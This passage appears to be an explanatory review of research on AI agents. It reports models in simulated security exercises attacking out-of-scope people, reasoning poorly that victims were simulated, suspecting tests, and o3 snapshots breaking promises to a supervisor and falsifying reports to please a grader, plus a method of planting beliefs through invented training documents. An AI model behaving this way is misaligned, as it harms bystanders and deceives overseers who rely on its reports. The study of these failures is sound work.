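That last result is alarming, because people would not keep an assistant that ignored a direct prohibition 12 per cent of the time. It also gives some support to people who prefer giving a model instructions to having it infer what they want. One plain order stopped the model in 22 of 25 runs, while facts from which it could have worked out that it should stop had no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the order appeared in the model's own notes, whereas it would normally come from the developer or the user, so the test may understate how well models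 obey.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would hurt real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a discrepancy between answers and actions in just three models. So some of the apparent conflict between knowledge and action may arise because asking about harm draws attention to it, and a busy agent may not ask itself that question. Models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model.

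When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, its arguments were poor. It noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 types of argument they judged clearly invalid. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable ones, and every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They called this motivated reasoning and suspected that the motive was to finish the task, but they had no access to the training data that might have confirmed this.

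This is a problem for designs that rely on an agent's doubts. The robot in the off-switch game has no reason to wait for permission once it has settled every doubt in favour of its plan. The finding also weakens one of Herd's safeguards, in which the principal asks the agent how it would interpret various commands, because Mythos 5 would have given reassuring answers.

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Each exercise had a named target that was in scope, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone out of scope.

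| Model | Runs that reached the final step | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
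| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable model with the same attitude might not hold back. The fall in scores from Mythos 5 to Anthropic's later models is encouraging, but the later models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the fall reflected better behaviour. With GPT-6 Astra, suspicion may have had the opposite effect. It stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it believed that no real people were involved.

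All these tests were security exercises, in which the model's job is to break into things and part of the world really is simulated. An assistant that books appointments has far less reason to treat a real person as part of a simulation. But the narrow goal didn't prevent harm in these tests. The task was to retrieve one piece of data from one named target, which is about as limited and clearly stated as a goal can be. The model had little trouble understanding the request, and the harm came from what it was willing to do to other people to fulfil it.

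### Whose wishes training favours

Training could produce the task-finishing motive that Järviniemi and colleagues suspected. In reinforcement learning, a language model's reward often comes from an automated *grader* that scores its outputs. A model that aims to do what users intend and one that aims for a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

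The researchers chose programming style preferences that make no practical difference, such as whether to write text in single or double quotation marks. They then generated thousands of invented documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, and trained the model further on them. Their first attempt failed because the documents described only one party's preferences. Models that learned that one party liked a certain style inferred that the others probably liked it too, so a model serving its developer and a model serving its grader changed in the same way.

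The solution was to put the grader's and users' preferences in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double, and another copy learns the reverse. If the copies then use different quotation marks, the difference shows whose preference the model follows. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open model that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the version meant to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The team thought it had trained that version less thoroughly than the others.

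They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from early to late in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the later snapshots sided more often with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. Longer training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general. The shift towards the grader was clear in two of the four main tests. In the other two it was smaller and the evidence was mixed, and the researchers could not establish why.

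A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
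|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Learning that the grader rewarded finishing, rather than the reverse, roughly doubled the odds that the early snapshot would break its promise and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by nearly 70. The late snapshot broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents, so it seems to have put finishing first by default. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report.

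In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task succeeded. But it reasoned that the grader would run its tests and fail incomplete work, so it made the promise and broke it. It had correctly inferred what its developer wanted but gave that less weight than the score, so more accurate value learning, narrow or ambitious, would not have prevented the broken promise.

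Whether an agent cares about what its user wants or about its score affects whether its mistakes can be corrected. When a user tells her agent that nine o'clock doesn't suit her, it should stop suggesting that time because she said so. An agent that cares about its score will also stop, provided that her complaints affect the score, so she will see the same improvement from either one. The two behave differently when she can't judge the work. Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking model is likely to fail in such cases, where oversight is absent, flawed or no longer influences it.

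The researchers' tests involved programming, and the beliefs they planted were false and sometimes absurd. They found that some models recognise questions about graders and users as a test and answer accordingly, so they changed the models' beliefs through training instead of describing the grader in the prompt. Explicit training in cheating made the tendency worse. After such training, the shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

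The o3 snapshots had not gone through the safety training in which developers teach a model to respect what users and developers want. That training might remove much of the effect, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that it reliably would. A model that correctly anticipates what the safety training's grader rewards will score well there too, so the training will have nothing to penalise.
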